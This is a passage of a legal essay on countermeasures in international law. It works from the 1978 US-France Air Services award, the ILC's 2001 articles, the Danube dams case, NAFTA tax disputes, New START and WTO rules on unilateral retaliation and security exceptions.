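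In the same sentence, the tribunal required the response to stay within the general rules on armed force, so a state may not send aircraft or warships to enforce its reading of a treaty. The tribunal set out the other limits in the paragraphs that follow, and paragraph 81 on its own makes the right look wider than it is.

The tribunal did not say explicitly whether a state must be right that a breach occurred. Damrosch lists the passages where the arbitrators wrote of an "alleged" breach or one that exists in a state's view, and lawyers disagree about whether this wording protects a state that turns out to be mistaken. The answer did not affect the outcome in 1978, because the tribunal sided with the United States on Question A.

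The arbitrators also avoided two issues. They did not decide whether a countermeasure may concern a different obligation from the one allegedly broken, since both sides' measures affected air services under the same agreement. Both governments had argued about suspending a treaty after a material breach, but the tribunal never considered whether France's breach was material. The notes to the IILJ extract conclude from this that countermeasures are also available against minor breaches, which is the usual view today.

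### How large a response may be

Both governments accepted that a countermeasure must have "some degree of equivalence" with the alleged breach, but they disagreed about what to compare. The United States said that Air France's Los Angeles service was worth roughly as much as Pan Am's service to Paris. France said that Air France would have lost far more, and that its right to fly to Los Angeles was undisputed while Pan Am's right to change aircraft was not.

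The tribunal thought it had to weigh the importance of the questions of principle as well as the airlines' losses. France had objected in general to changes of gauge in third countries, and the United States had built its aviation policy on a large number of agreements with other countries. If France's view prevailed, other governments might adopt it. The arbitrators wrote that, in light of this, the American measures "do not appear to be clearly disproportionate".

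The arbitrators acknowledged that this judgement was only "a very approximative appreciation", because neither government had given them enough evidence to confirm or reject proportionality on these terms. They also asked only whether the measures were clearly disproportionate, which gave the United States the benefit of the doubt.

One good reason to count principles as well as financial losses is that a small breach may test whether a state will defend a right at all. A state that could respond only to its immediate financial losses would be easy to wear down. But there is no agreed way to measure how much a principle matters. A large state with many treaties can nearly always say that more is at stake for it than the present dispute, and on the tribunal's approach this would justify a larger response against a smaller partner.

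Reuter had a similar worry. He voted for the answer to Question B and accepted that principles count, but he wanted the tribunal to weigh them by their probable effects. He thought the two governments' real dispute was wider than the questions they had chosen to submit, and he called that choice "very artificial". Pan Am had proposed a more ambitious rearrangement of its services in October 1977, then reduced the plan in February 1978, citing late deliveries from Boeing. Reuter believed that proportionality should be judged against the whole dispute. He concluded that one could still have "serious doubts" about whether the American measures were proportionate, and that the tribunal had been unable to settle the point.

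The tribunal was also unsure what the United States had been trying to achieve. The United States might have wanted reciprocity, a faster settlement, or to make an example of France for other governments. If it wanted to make an example of France, the measures were partly a sanction. The arbitrators doubted that American officials had thought through their aims very carefully, and said France could understandably have misread them. They did not make the legality of the measures depend on which aim the United States had.

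### Countermeasures during negotiations

The 1946 agreement required the two aviation authorities to consult regularly and the governments to consult once a dispute arose. France said the United States had acted while negotiation was still possible. The tribunal was sympathetic to the idea that good faith obliges negotiating states not to make a dispute worse, but it held that neither general law nor the agreement forbade countermeasures during negotiations.

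The tribunal relied on the purpose of countermeasures, which it said was to restore equality between the parties and encourage them to keep negotiating. After 3 May, Air France was still flying to Los Angeles, but Pan Am could not fly its planned service to Paris. If the second order had taken effect, neither service would have operated. In the tribunal's words, the measures "restore in a negative way the symmetry of the initial positions".

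This symmetry exists only from the American point of view. France believed that Pan Am had never had the right to change aircraft in London. On that view, the positions were already equal before the Board acted, and the second order would have taken away an undisputed right. The tribunal partly acknowledged this by describing the starting position as an American "conviction". If a state may use its own conviction as the baseline, it can describe almost any countermeasure as restoring a balance, as France could have done with a response of its own.

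The tribunal warned that a countermeasure risks provoking a further reaction and so escalating the conflict. It had already described the events of that spring as an escalation, in which Pan Am ignored the French refusal, the police stopped its aircraft, and the Board issued its orders. Countermeasures, it said, should therefore be "a wager on the wisdom, not on the weakness of the other Party". A state should use them with great moderation while making a genuine effort to resolve the dispute.

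These are recommendations more than tests, since the tribunal did not say what would count as failing them. It gave most weight to the United States' offer of a quick way to settle the dispute. It thought such an offer especially important in aviation, where a disturbance in one part of the network can have unforeseeable effects elsewhere.

### When a tribunal can take over

France's main legal objection was that states with an arbitration clause should use it instead of retaliating. Damrosch quotes a 1934 resolution supporting this view from the Institute of International Law, an association of leading scholars. The resolution prohibited even unarmed reprisals where a judge or arbitrator had compulsory jurisdiction over the alleged breach and could promptly order interim measures, which are temporary orders that protect both sides' rights until the final decision. The prohibition did not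 apply if the accused state was trying to evade or delay the case.

The tribunal did not accept that an arbitration clause was enough by itself. It distinguished between several stages of a dispute:

- **Before a case reaches a tribunal**, the states are still in the period of negotiation and may take countermeasures. The arbitrators admitted that this "may be a regrettable solution" where both states have already promised to arbitrate. But they thought states might be more willing to make such promises if they kept some means of pressure until a tribunal could act.
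- **Once the tribunal can act**, the right to start countermeasures disappears to the extent that the tribunal has the means to achieve what they were for. It has those means if it can order interim measures, or at least recommend them. It may also end countermeasures that are already in force.
- **If its interim powers are narrow**, states may keep part of the right.
- **Where an institution ensures some enforcement of the obligations**, countermeasures lose their justification. The tribunal attributed this to the enforcement, not to the mere fact that proceedings are under way.

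The tribunal therefore cared more about what a court can do than about whether one exists. A state gives up its own means of pressure when a court can protect it until the case is decided.

Under the 1946 agreement, either government could begin an arbitration alone. But each had two months to name an arbitrator, and they then had another month to agree on the third. If that failed, the President of the International Court of Justice would make the appointments. Pan Am could have lost a summer's flights before there was a tribunal to ask for interim measures. The tribunal held that countermeasures were not excluded during this time, but that a state using them "must do everything in its power to expedite the arbitration". It found that the United States had done so, having proposed arbitration the day after the incident at Orly and five days before the Board's first order.

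The agreement of 11 July fits this scheme closely because it gave the tribunal power to order interim measures and required the Board to cancel its orders immediately. The American measures ended before the arbitrators met, so the arbitrators did not have to decide what happens to countermeasures that a state keeps in force during proceedings. They also did not have to consider a dispute that no tribunal will ever hear. The United States justified its pressure partly as a way of getting to arbitration sooner. A state that refuses arbitration altogether cannot claim to have done what the tribunal praised, even though it can quote paragraph 81.

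Whether the pressure worked is uncertain. France told the tribunal that the United States had kept the orders in place to make France accept a binding decision on Question A, a fast timetable and the interim flights. The United States replied that France had itself thought binding arbitration the best solution. The timing gives France's claim some support, because the governments signed only one day before Air France would have lost its flights. But France had accepted arbitration in principle by 13 May, when the only American measure was an order to file schedules.

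### How the United States used the award

American legislators cited the award within a year. In 1979 Congress added a power modelled on Part 213 to the Federal Aviation Act and allowed the government to retaliate without a hearing. In a report quoted by Damrosch, the Senate Commerce Committee relied on the award as confirming a right to take "proportional countermeasures" when a foreign government violates an agreement. The passage she quotes does not mention the tribunal's expectation that the retaliating state will also try to speed up arbitration.

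Part 213 is still in use. On 19 July 2025, the U.S. Department of Transportation, in its *Order to File Schedules* (2025), required Aeromexico, Volaris, Viva Aerobus and other Mexican airlines to file their schedules, the same first step as in the order of 9 May 1978. It accused Mexico of disregarding a 2015 aviation agreement. In October the department took the second step and disapproved a series of existing and planned flights, including a Volaris service between Mexico City and Newark.

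## Countermeasures taken on a mistaken reading of the law

Suppose that, in the visa example, state A responds to the exclusion of its remote workers by demanding visas from B's citizens. Some years later, a court with jurisdiction adopts B's reading of the treaty. Under that reading, "short visits" never included remote work, so only A had broken its promise. A had sincerely believed that B was in breach, but the Air Services award does not settle whether that belief excuses A.

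If a sincere belief that B had breached its obligations is enough, A's visa requirement was a lawful countermeasure until the court ruled. If B must actually have committed a breach, A has been in breach itself since it introduced the requirement and owes B reparation.

### Belief in a breach or an actual breach

The view that a state's belief in a breach is enough to justify countermeasures relies partly on the wording of the award. In paragraph 81, the arbitrators gave a state the right to respond when a situation results in a violation "in one State's view". In paragraph 84, they described countermeasures as justified by a violation "allegedly committed" by the other state. The practical argument is that states take countermeasures before anyone has ruled and cannot know how a tribunal would decide. If a state that guesses wrong becomes a wrongdoer itself, cautious governments may not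 respond even to real breaches.

The International Law Commission took the opposite view in its 2001 articles. Article 49 allows countermeasures only against a state "which is responsible for an internationally wrongful act". In *Countermeasures*, the Commission explained that this standard is objective. A state that takes countermeasures "acts at its peril" and may be responsible for its own wrongful conduct if its view of the other state's conduct turns out to be wrong.

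The UN General Assembly commended the articles to governments in December 2001, and courts use them often. The United Nations' *Materials on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2012) counts 154 instances of international courts and other bodies referring to the articles or their commentaries up to January 2010.

The Commission's rule is better, mainly because it prevents a cycle of lawful retaliation. If A's honest belief made its visa requirement lawful, B could retaliate in the equally honest belief that the requirement was unlawful. A could then respond to that, and each step would be lawful as long as the government taking it was sincere. Under the objective standard, A's requirement and B's retaliation cannot both be lawful, because B had to accept a proportionate response if it was in breach, and A had no excuse if B was not.

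A rule based on belief would also treat the two states unequally. If B had misread the treaty when it turned the remote workers away, its sincerity would not excuse it, because international law does not generally require fault for a breach. It would be odd to excuse A for the same misreading because it was retaliating. B's citizens would suffer for an error they did not make.

The worry about cautious governments has some force, but a cautious government can still use retorsion, which is lawful whether or not B broke the treaty. For example, A can cancel the scholarships it voluntarily gives to B's students.

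### The Commission's footnote on the award

The Commission wrote in a footnote that paragraph 81 does not mean the United States could have taken countermeasures "whether or not France was in breach". Its reason was that the tribunal had found an actual French breach, to which the American measures responded.

The award in the United Nations' *Case concerning the Air Service Agreement of 27 March 1946* (1978) does not quite support that reason. The governments had asked in the abstract whether an American airline had the right to change to a smaller aircraft in London. In paragraph 27, the tribunal said nobody had asked it to state whether any fact or situation amounted to a breach. It then answered that the right existed provided the service was continuous. It made no formal finding that Pan Am's service met this condition, or that the French police had broken the agreement by sending the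 aircraft back from Orly.

The arbitrators did not themselves infer a breach, though a reader easily can, since they discussed Pan Am's route and thought a smaller aircraft suited it. Even after answering the question about aircraft, they called the violation "alleged" when they turned to the American measures.

Paragraph 74 is the hardest passage for both sides. The tribunal said that it had to consider whether the American action was lawful "regardless of the answer" on whether France had violated the agreement. Taken alone, this suggests that the action could be lawful without an actual breach. In the next sentence, however, the tribunal asked whether the action would have been unlawful even assuming that France had broken the agreement first. Because it assumed a breach, it did not decide whether the action would have been lawful without one.

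The pleadings support the Commission's position better than its own footnote does. Both governments accepted that reprisals require an earlier breach. The United States argued only that France had committed one, whether or not an arbitral tribunal had confirmed the American right. Neither government asked the arbitrators to hold that an honest mistake would be enough to justify reprisals.

The Commission was therefore right that the award does not protect a mistaken state, but wrong to say that the tribunal held France to be in breach. Other sources gave its position firmer support. At the 1930 Hague conference on codifying international law, every state that responded on this point considered a prior wrongful act necessary for reprisals. The International Court of Justice said the same in 1997.

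### What else a countermeasure must satisfy

Even after an actual breach, the law limits how the injured state may respond. Willem Riphagen, who presided over the 1978 tribunal, later worked on the rules as the Commission's special rapporteur. The Commission based the procedural conditions in Article 52 on the tribunal's remarks. The American measures of 1978 would have met most of the conditions that the Commission adopted in 2001.

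| Condition in the 2001 articles | The American measures of 1978 |
|---|---|
| The target state has committed a breach (Article 49) | The tribunal assumed that France had |
| The aim is to obtain compliance, not to punish (Article 49) | The tribunal was unsure of the aim and did not make legality depend on it |
| The measure is temporary and, as far as possible, reversible (Article 49) | Air France would have lost its flights only while France kept Pan Am from changing aircraft in London |
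| The measure does not involve force or affect fundamental human rights, humanitarian bans on reprisals or other peremptory norms (Article 50) | The orders concerned only schedules and flights |
| The state still honours dispute procedures and the inviolability of diplomats (Article 50) | The United States proposed arbitration before the first order |
| The measure is commensurate with the injury (Article 51) | The tribunal found the measures not "clearly disproportionate" |
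| The injured state first demands compliance, gives notice and offers to negotiate (Article 52) | The embassy asked France to reconsider in March, and the Board issued the order against Air France's flights six weeks before it was due to start |
| The state suspends the measure once the breach has ended and a court that can bind both sides has the case (Article 52) | The Board had to cancel its orders on the day the governments agreed to arbitrate |
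| The state ends the measure once the other has complied (Article 53) | The measures had already ended before the award |

The conditions differ from the 1978 award on some points, including proportionality. The arbitrators had asked only whether the measures were clearly disproportionate. The Commission deliberately worded Article 51 as a positive requirement that a countermeasure "must be commensurate with the injury suffered", taking into account the gravity of the breach and the rights in question. It feared that a negative test would allow too much latitude in a field where states might abuse their power.

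The Commission was in one respect more generous to the injured state than the arbitrators had been. Article 52 requires that state to suspend its countermeasures once a tribunal has the case, but only if the breach has also ceased. Under the article's wording, A could keep its visa requirement if B were still turning tourists away while a court heard the case. A could also resume a suspended countermeasure if B refused to take part in the proceedings or ignored a court order.

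The Commission also cited the award for the rule that a state must first demand compliance. The paragraphs it cited discuss the duties to negotiate and to avoid making a dispute worse, but do not mention a formal demand. France had argued that the United States needed to make one, but the tribunal did not rule on that argument separately. The International Court of Justice stated the requirement expressly in 1997, so the rule does not depend on the citation.

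Advance notice can make a countermeasure ineffective. If B has money in A's banks and learns that A intends to freeze it, B can move it within hours. Article 52 therefore lets an injured state take urgent countermeasures that are necessary to preserve its rights without giving notice first. The Commission gave temporary asset freezes as an example. An actual breach is still required, and a state that acts in a hurry is more likely to be wrong about whether one occurred.

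Some obligations stay in force whatever the other state has done. A could not arrest B's diplomats over the remote workers. The Commission reasoned that if states could target diplomats in this way, diplomats would in effect be "resident hostages". A also could not refuse to use a dispute procedure in the visa treaty on the ground that B had broken the treaty, because that procedure may be the only way to find out whether B had.

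### The diversion of the Danube

A dispute over dams on the Danube shows that a state can be right about a breach and still respond unlawfully. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build and run a joint system of dams and locks at Gabčíkovo and Nagymaros. Hungary suspended work at Nagymaros in May 1989, citing the danger to the environment and to Budapest's drinking water, and later abandoned it. Czechoslovakia had nearly finished its part at Gabčíkovo. After talks failed, it built a substitute dam, known as Variant C, on its own territory. In October 1992 it diverted 80 to 90 per cent of the river's water into a canal that served its power plant.

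In its 1997 judgment in *Case Concerning the Gabcikovo-Nagymaros Project*, the International Court of Justice ruled against both states. It held that Hungary had not been entitled to abandon the works. It then considered whether Hungary's breach justified Variant C as a countermeasure. Slovakia, which had taken over the case after Czechoslovakia split, made this argument only in the alternative. Variant C responded to an earlier wrongful act by Hungary, and Czechoslovakia had repeatedly asked Hungary to resume the works. But the Court held that Variant C was disproportionate, and therefore not a lawful countermeasure, because the diversion deprived Hungary of its equitable and reasonable share of a river that belonged to both countries.

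Slovakia's best argument was that Hungary had agreed to a diversion in 1977. The Court answered that Hungary had agreed only to a joint project with shared benefits, and had not forfeited its basic rights in the river by breaking the treaty. Like the Air Services tribunal, the Court weighed the kind of right at stake as well as the size of the losses. This approach had favoured the state taking countermeasures in 1978, but it counted against the state taking them in 1997.

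Czechoslovakia mainly argued that it was carrying out the treaty as closely as it could without Hungary. Nothing in the judgment suggests that this was insincere. But the Court compared Variant C with the treaty's terms and found that it violated them, without asking what Czechoslovakia had believed.

The Court applied an objective standard to Hungary too. Hungary pleaded necessity, which can excuse a breach if the breach was the only way to protect an essential interest from "a grave and imminent peril". The Court said that the state concerned is "not the sole judge" of whether the conditions for necessity are met. It accepted that Hungary's environmental concerns related to an essential interest, but found that uncertainty about the dams' effects did not establish a peril. The Court also thought Hungary had other ways to respond, such as treating the river water before supplying it to Budapest.

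The Commission treats necessity and countermeasures alike as excuses. If a state's fear of a peril does not establish that the peril exists, then its belief that another state has committed a breach should not establish the breach either.

### A breach that no tribunal could establish

Mexico put the argument from honest belief to a tribunal in *Corn Products International v Mexico*. Mexico had taxed soft drinks sweetened with high-fructose corn syrup. Corn Products, an American company whose Mexican business made the syrup, brought a claim under the investment chapter of the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). Mexico replied that the tax was a countermeasure against the United States, which it alleged had kept Mexican sugar out of the US market and then obstructed the NAFTA procedure for settling the dispute.

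The tribunal had no power to decide whether the United States had done either of these things, since the United States was not a party to the case. Mexico quoted paragraph 81 and argued that it did not need to prove a breach, only that it had genuinely believed it had a reasonable prospect of proving one before a competent tribunal.

The tribunal rejected Mexico's defence in its 2008 decision. It called an earlier violation "an absolute precondition" of the right to take countermeasures, according to the summary in *Countermeasures*. Mexico had to prove every element of its defence and could not prove this one. The tribunal also refused Mexico's request to pause the case until another body had ruled on the sugar dispute.

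The Corn Products decision is the clearest rejection of the argument from honest belief, but it carries limited weight because the tribunal's remarks on belief were unnecessary to the result. The tribunal had already rejected Mexico's defence for a different reason. A countermeasure excuses a breach only towards the state that did wrong, and the tribunal held that NAFTA gave investors rights of their own. Mexico therefore could not justify breaking its obligations to Corn Products by pointing to anything the United States had done.

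Mexico may have been right about the sugar. If so, it lost this part of its defence because no tribunal with the power to decide that had heard the dispute. If Mexico was also right that the United States had blocked the dispute procedure, a state could commit a breach, obstruct the only body able to confirm it, and so deprive its opponent of the defence. Mexico's test would avoid that result, but it would also excuse Mexico if the United States had done nothing wrong. A better answer would be to let a tribunal examine the alleged breach solely to decide the defence, though the *Corn Products* tribunal thought its jurisdiction did not extend that far.

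Another tribunal had considered Mexico's tax in 2007, in a claim by Archer Daniels Midland and Tate & Lyle, and rejected the defence on different grounds. It found that Mexico had not enacted the tax to induce the United States to comply with NAFTA. It also found the tax disproportionate, because Mexico could have pursued that aim without impairing the protection it owed to investors. The tribunal could therefore assess the countermeasure without deciding whether the United States had broken the agreement.

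### Suspending the treaty for a material breach

Instead of taking a countermeasure, an injured state may claim the right to suspend or end the treaty under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, but only for a material breach. The Commission left the subject out of its 2001 articles because it belongs to the law of treaties.

The procedure is also stricter. Under Article 65, a state must notify the other parties of the step it proposes and its reasons, and must give them at least three months to object, except in cases of special urgency. If a party objects, the parties must seek a peaceful solution. A state that merely announces that a treaty is suspended has not complied, even if its complaint is justified.

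Hungary made several mistakes of this kind in the Danube case. On 19 May 1992 it gave notice that it would end the 1977 treaty in six days, mainly because Czechoslovakia was building Variant C. The International Court of Justice held that construction on Czechoslovakia's own territory did not break the treaty, and that the breach came only with the diversion in October, so there was no breach when Hungary gave notice. Hungary had also relied on violations of other treaties. The Court said these might justify countermeasures, but that only a material breach of the treaty itself allows a state to end it.

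The Court added that Hungary had prejudiced its right to terminate the treaty by breaking it first. It also found that violations by both sides had not ended the treaty. The Court thought that letting a state unilaterally set aside a treaty on that ground would set a dangerous precedent.

A state that wrongly suspends a treaty runs much the same risk as one that takes a mistaken countermeasure. The treaty remains in force, and each failure to perform it is a breach unless the state has some other excuse. A state that takes a countermeasure at least accepts that it is still bound and should resume performance when the other state complies, while one that claims to have suspended the treaty denies that it owes any performance in the meantime.

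### New START

Russia and the United States took these two routes in 2023. Their New START treaty, signed in 2010, limited deployed strategic nuclear weapons and provided for inspections, notifications and exchanges of data. *United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* traces the dispute to American allegations, reported to Congress in January 2023, that Russia was not meeting its obligations. On 21 February President Vladimir Putin said that Russia would suspend its participation, though Reuters noted that he had not formally withdrawn from the treaty. Meduza's *U.S. announces countermeasures in response to Russia’s violation of New START* (2023) dates the suspension itself to 28 February.

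In its fact sheet of 1 June 2023, *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty*, the U.S. State Department called Russia's suspension of the treaty "legally invalid". It said that Russia was still bound by the treaty and was violating it, and described the U.S. response as "lawful countermeasures".

The United States responded in stages. In March it stopped taking part in the twice-yearly exchange of detailed data. From 1 June it also withheld daily notifications about the status and location of missiles and launchers, withheld data from missile test flights, and refused inspections on American territory, according to Arms Control Today's *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal*. It kept to the treaty's limits on the number of weapons and, the Arms Control Association reported, continued to publish its overall totals.

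The American government evidently had the Commission's conditions in mind. The U.S. State Department (2023) called the measures proportionate and reversible and said they were meant to bring Russia back into compliance. The United States had told Russia about them in advance and offered to reverse them if Russia resumed performance. American and Russian officials had met the week before, but Russia refused to change course. The measures also closely matched what Russia was withholding, which makes them easier to defend as proportionate than the 1978 order against Air France.

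The United States could resume notifications at any time, but it could not restore the value of those it had withheld, which weakens the claim that its countermeasure was reversible. The Commission used this example, observing that notice of an activity "is of no value" once the activity has taken place. However, countermeasures need to be reversible only as far as possible, and it is hard to think of a milder response that would have mirrored Russia's conduct.

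Under Article 72 of the Vienna Convention, a valid suspension releases both parties from performing the suspended provisions towards each other. If the United States was wrong and Russia's suspension was valid, the United States owed Russia no notifications either, so withholding them was not a breach. On this point, the American response carried little legal risk on either reading of the law.

The greater danger was that Russia might have had a different justification. Russia had its own complaints about how the United States converted weapons systems, which, according to the Deep Cuts Commission's *New START's Uncertain Future*, it could have pursued if both sides had returned to the treaty. If the American conversions broke the treaty and Russia's refusal to perform met the conditions for a countermeasure, the United States was retaliating against a lawful act. However, Russia called its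 step a suspension, the United States denied that it had any legal basis, and no court had jurisdiction to decide between them.

The treaty expired in February 2026, so countermeasures could no longer return either government to performing it. Expiry does not cancel responsibility for earlier breaches, and the Commission allows countermeasures to obtain reparation after a breach has ended. But it is difficult to say what would count as reparation for three years of missing information about missiles.

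### Risk without a ruling

The Commission's warning that a state acts "at its own risk" is easiest to understand when a tribunal will eventually decide the dispute. If the state loses, it must end the measure and make good the damage. If no tribunal ever rules, the state is still legally responsible for a mistaken countermeasure, but nobody has the authority to hold it responsible.

If B thinks that A's visa requirement is unlawful, it may demand compensation and, if A refuses, take countermeasures of its own, also at its own risk. In practice, A therefore risks B's reaction, which depends more on B's strength than on whether A misread the treaty. A small state may suffer heavily for a response that was fully justified, while a large one can be wrong with few consequences. The Commission acknowledged that the inequality of states makes the abuse of countermeasures more likely, but its conditions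 cannot correct that inequality without someone to apply them.

The United States took only a slight legal risk even in Air Services, the leading case. If the arbitrators had sided with France on the change of aircraft in 1978, the United States would have had no breach to justify its orders. But Air France had not lost any flights, and the tribunal's answer about the orders was only advisory.

Still, a government cannot be sure that its measure will never come before a judge. Hungary and Slovakia agreed to go to the International Court of Justice after the Danube had been diverted, and the Court then judged decisions that both sides had taken up to eight years earlier. A claim can also come from an unexpected party, as when Mexico aimed its tax at the United States and an American company brought a claim against it.

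The objective standard also means that a government's lawyers have to advise on whether the other state broke the treaty, not merely on whether ministers could honestly say they thought it had. If the evidence is doubtful, it is sensible to choose a response that will do little harm if the accusation proves false. The United States did roughly this in 2023, when it withheld information from Russia but kept to the limits on warheads and launchers. If it had exceeded those limits instead, it could not have undone the effects simply by sending Russia the missing data.

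## Treaties that reserve the decision to each state or take it away

States act on their own reading of a treaty, at their own risk, unless they have agreed otherwise. The Air Services tribunal made an exception in paragraph 81 for obligations under particular treaties, and the International Law Commission also lets states replace its rules on countermeasures. Treaty rules on breach and disputes that replace the general ones are called a special regime.

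A treaty can take the decision away from individual states or expressly leave it with them. Many do some of each, because finding the facts, judging whether they amount to a breach, and authorising a response are separate decisions.

| Arrangement | Who finds the facts | Who finds the breach | Who authorises a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special rules | Each state | Each state | Each state, at its own risk |
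| Dispute rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO) | A panel | The panel, subject to appeal | All members together, who can refuse only by consensus |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency | The agency's board, for breaches of inspection agreements | Mainly the UN Security Council |
| Security Council resolution of 2015 on the nuclear deal with Iran | The same inspectors | Any participant in the deal that believes there is a serious breach | Nobody: old sanctions return unless the Council votes to keep them lifted |

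### What WTO members promised not to do

The WTO's dispute rules go furthest in taking these decisions away from individual states. Under Article 23, in the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, a member that wants redress for a breach of the WTO agreements must use the WTO's procedures. It may not determine on its own that a violation has occurred, and it needs authorisation from the Dispute Settlement Body, in which all members sit, before it retaliates.

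Suppose state A believes that state B is charging a higher tariff on steel than it promised. A must first consult B. If that fails, A can ask for a panel, which finds the facts and interprets the agreement. The Dispute Settlement Body then adopts the panel's report unless a party appeals or every member present agrees to reject it. The winning state is unlikely to agree to reject the report, so adoption is close to automatic.

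B then gets a reasonable time to comply, normally no more than fifteen months. If B does not comply and the two cannot agree on compensation, A may ask the members for authorisation to withhold trade concessions from B. They can refuse only by consensus, so A will get it. B can still ask an arbitrator to check whether the retaliation is equivalent to the harm, and A must wait for the decision before retaliating.

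Under rules like these, the United States would have had to win its case against France in 1978 before acting against Air France, and then match its response to its losses. But the WTO cannot collect a penalty, so A still has to retaliate through its own tariffs, which will not hurt B much if A is a small market.

Governments accepted these limits as part of a bargain. In the 1980s, the United States often retaliated alone under Section 301 of its Trade Act, arguing that the older trade procedures did not work because the losing party could block a ruling. Japan's trade ministry, METI, points out that strict deadlines and near-automatic decisions removed that excuse.

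The European Communities tested the bargain in 1999 by challenging the American statute itself. The statute required the US Trade Representative to determine by a deadline whether another country was denying American rights, even if the WTO case was still in progress. The WTO panel compared this to two farmers who had often fought over trespassing and agreed to leave all such disputes to the police and the courts. One then put up a sign warning that trespassers "may be shot on sight". The panel thought this threat was inconsistent with his promise, even though he had not shot anyone. It found that the statute's wording was, on its face, a violation of Article 23.

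The United States nevertheless won the case because its government had undertaken not to make such determinations before WTO proceedings ended. The panel added that its finding would no longer hold if the United States withdrew the undertaking, according to the extract published by Third World Network.

Under Article 23, WTO members have kept the right to interpret their agreements themselves (auto-interpretation) but have given up the right to retaliate on that basis. The panel took "determination" to mean a more or less final decision, and excluded opinions that a government forms before it seeks redress. Canada told the panel that it always satisfied itself that it had a legitimate claim before bringing a case, and a government could hardly do otherwise.

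They gave it up only for WTO matters. In 2018 the United States imposed tariffs on China over forced technology transfer, state-backed purchases of American firms and the theft of trade secrets by hacking. The IELP Blog's *The Elephant in the Room* (2020) argues that the last two practices fall outside the WTO agreements, so Article 23 did not forbid the United States from acting against them unilaterally. China retaliated against a tariff, which is a WTO matter, so its retaliation broke Article 23 from the start. This is probably the right reading of the text, but it favours the state that moves first. China would have had to pay the American duties for years while it waited for authorisation to respond.

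Brazil has now raised the same issue. In July 2026 the United States imposed two extra duties on Brazilian goods, of 25 and 12.5 per cent, after Section 301 investigations. Raja (2026) reports in *Trade* that the United States had determined that Brazil's practices were "unreasonable" or discriminatory. Brazil claims that Article 23 prohibits this kind of unilateral determination. The article would be easy to evade if a government only had to call a practice unreasonable instead of unlawful. But a panel cannot extend it to every grievance, because members never agreed to bring disputes about matters such as anti-corruption enforcement to the WTO.

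On 24 November 2026, the United States opposed Brazil's first request for a panel, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). Under the dispute rules, the United States cannot block a second request.

### Appeals that nobody can hear

Brazil may well win before a panel and gain little from it. The WTO's Appellate Body is supposed to have seven members, three of whom hear each appeal. The United States blocked new appointments, and since December 2019 the body has had too few members to hear a case. But a losing party can still appeal, and the Dispute Settlement Body may not adopt a panel report until the appeal is complete. The Congressional Research Service's *Dispute Settlement in the WTO and U.S. Trade Agreements* explains that reports under appeal therefore cannot be enforced. In effect, the losing party can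 again block a ruling, a power that governments had removed in exchange for the ban on unilateral retaliation.

The winning state is in some ways worse off than it would be with no special regime. It has a neutral finding that the other side broke the rules, but no adopted ruling, so it cannot get authorisation to retaliate. Article 23 still forbids it to retaliate without that authorisation.

Some governments have not accepted this. In 2021 the European Union gave itself the power to retaliate when it wins before a panel and the other party appeals to the empty Appellate Body and refuses an alternative. Brazil passed a similar law in 2022. After Indonesia appealed a ruling against its ban on exporting nickel ore, the EU opened a public consultation in 2023 on using its new power.

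The EU relied on the general law of countermeasures. The Air Services award partly supports this, because the arbitrators thought states lose the right to take countermeasures only to the extent that a tribunal can achieve the same purpose. But Article 23 does not make the ban depend on a working Appellate Body, and a state that ignores the ban commits its own breach unless it has an excuse. The EU's approach is still much narrower than a return to self-help, because a panel has found the facts and the breach, and the EU would supply only the authorisation.

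At the meeting of 24 November 2026, 132 members proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the vacancies, and the United States again refused. It said the Appellate Body had created rights and obligations that members never agreed to, and recalled having identified 56 examples. Some members have joined an interim arrangement under which arbitrators hear appeals between them, but the United States has not. Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026) reports that the ministerial conference in Yaoundé in March 2026 produced no meaningful outcome on WTO reform. In October members discussed making panel reports final, which would end the tactic but leave no way to correct a panel's mistake.

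### "Which it considers necessary"

The same trade agreements contain a clause that gives a decision back to each state. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". A clause that lets a state act on what it considers necessary or true is called self-judging. The article covers actions relating to nuclear materials, actions relating to arms and military supplies, and actions taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

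The members disagree about how much of this sentence the words "it considers" govern. They may cover only whether the action is necessary, or everything, including whether there is an emergency.

For decades no panel ruled on the question. Then Ukraine complained that Russia was stopping Ukrainian goods from crossing its territory to Central Asia. Russia replied that an emergency had existed since 2014 and that the clause was entirely self-judging. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Landmark ruling on the WTO national security exception* (2019), Russia asked the panel only to record that it had invoked the clause. The United States, a third party in the case, also argued that no panel could review a member's decision on its own security.

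The panel disagreed in April 2019. ASIL reports that it held that it had jurisdiction, and Mayer Brown (2019) quotes its finding that the clause was "not totally 'self-judging'". The panel's main reason was that the three listed situations would not limit anything if each member could decide for itself whether they existed. An emergency is a fact that a panel can assess, and this panel took it to mean armed conflict, a serious crisis or general instability in or around a state, not an ordinary political or economic dispute.

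The panel still left Russia considerable discretion. A member may generally define its own essential security interests and decide what is necessary to protect them. It must do so in good faith, which means stating those interests clearly enough to show that they are genuine and choosing measures that are not an implausible way to protect them. The further the emergency is from armed conflict, the more the member has to explain.

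Relations between Russia and Ukraine clearly met this test, and the panel ruled for Russia even though it had rejected Russia's argument about who decides. The case note *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* calls it unusual for a WTO panel to find no violation on any of the claims. Neither side appealed.

In 2020 a panel applied the same test to Saudi Arabia, which had cut off relations with Qatar. The panel accepted that there was an emergency, and that stopping a Qatari broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers was a plausible response to it. But it saw no connection between the emergency and Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute a channel that was pirating the broadcaster's programmes. A state can therefore fail even a lenient test if its measure has little to do with security.

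### The United States and the limits of review

Panels considered the American position directly in 2022. Four years earlier, the United States had put tariffs of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium, arguing that imports were weakening industries its defence depended on. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey complained. The panels held that worldwide overproduction of steel and aluminium was not an emergency in international relations, because it was far less grave than a war.

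Later that month another panel ruled on an American order that goods from Hong Kong carry the label "China". The United States had issued the order after Beijing tightened its control of the territory. The panel accepted that the United States was seriously concerned, but it found no emergency here either, noting that the country still traded with Hong Kong and China much as before.

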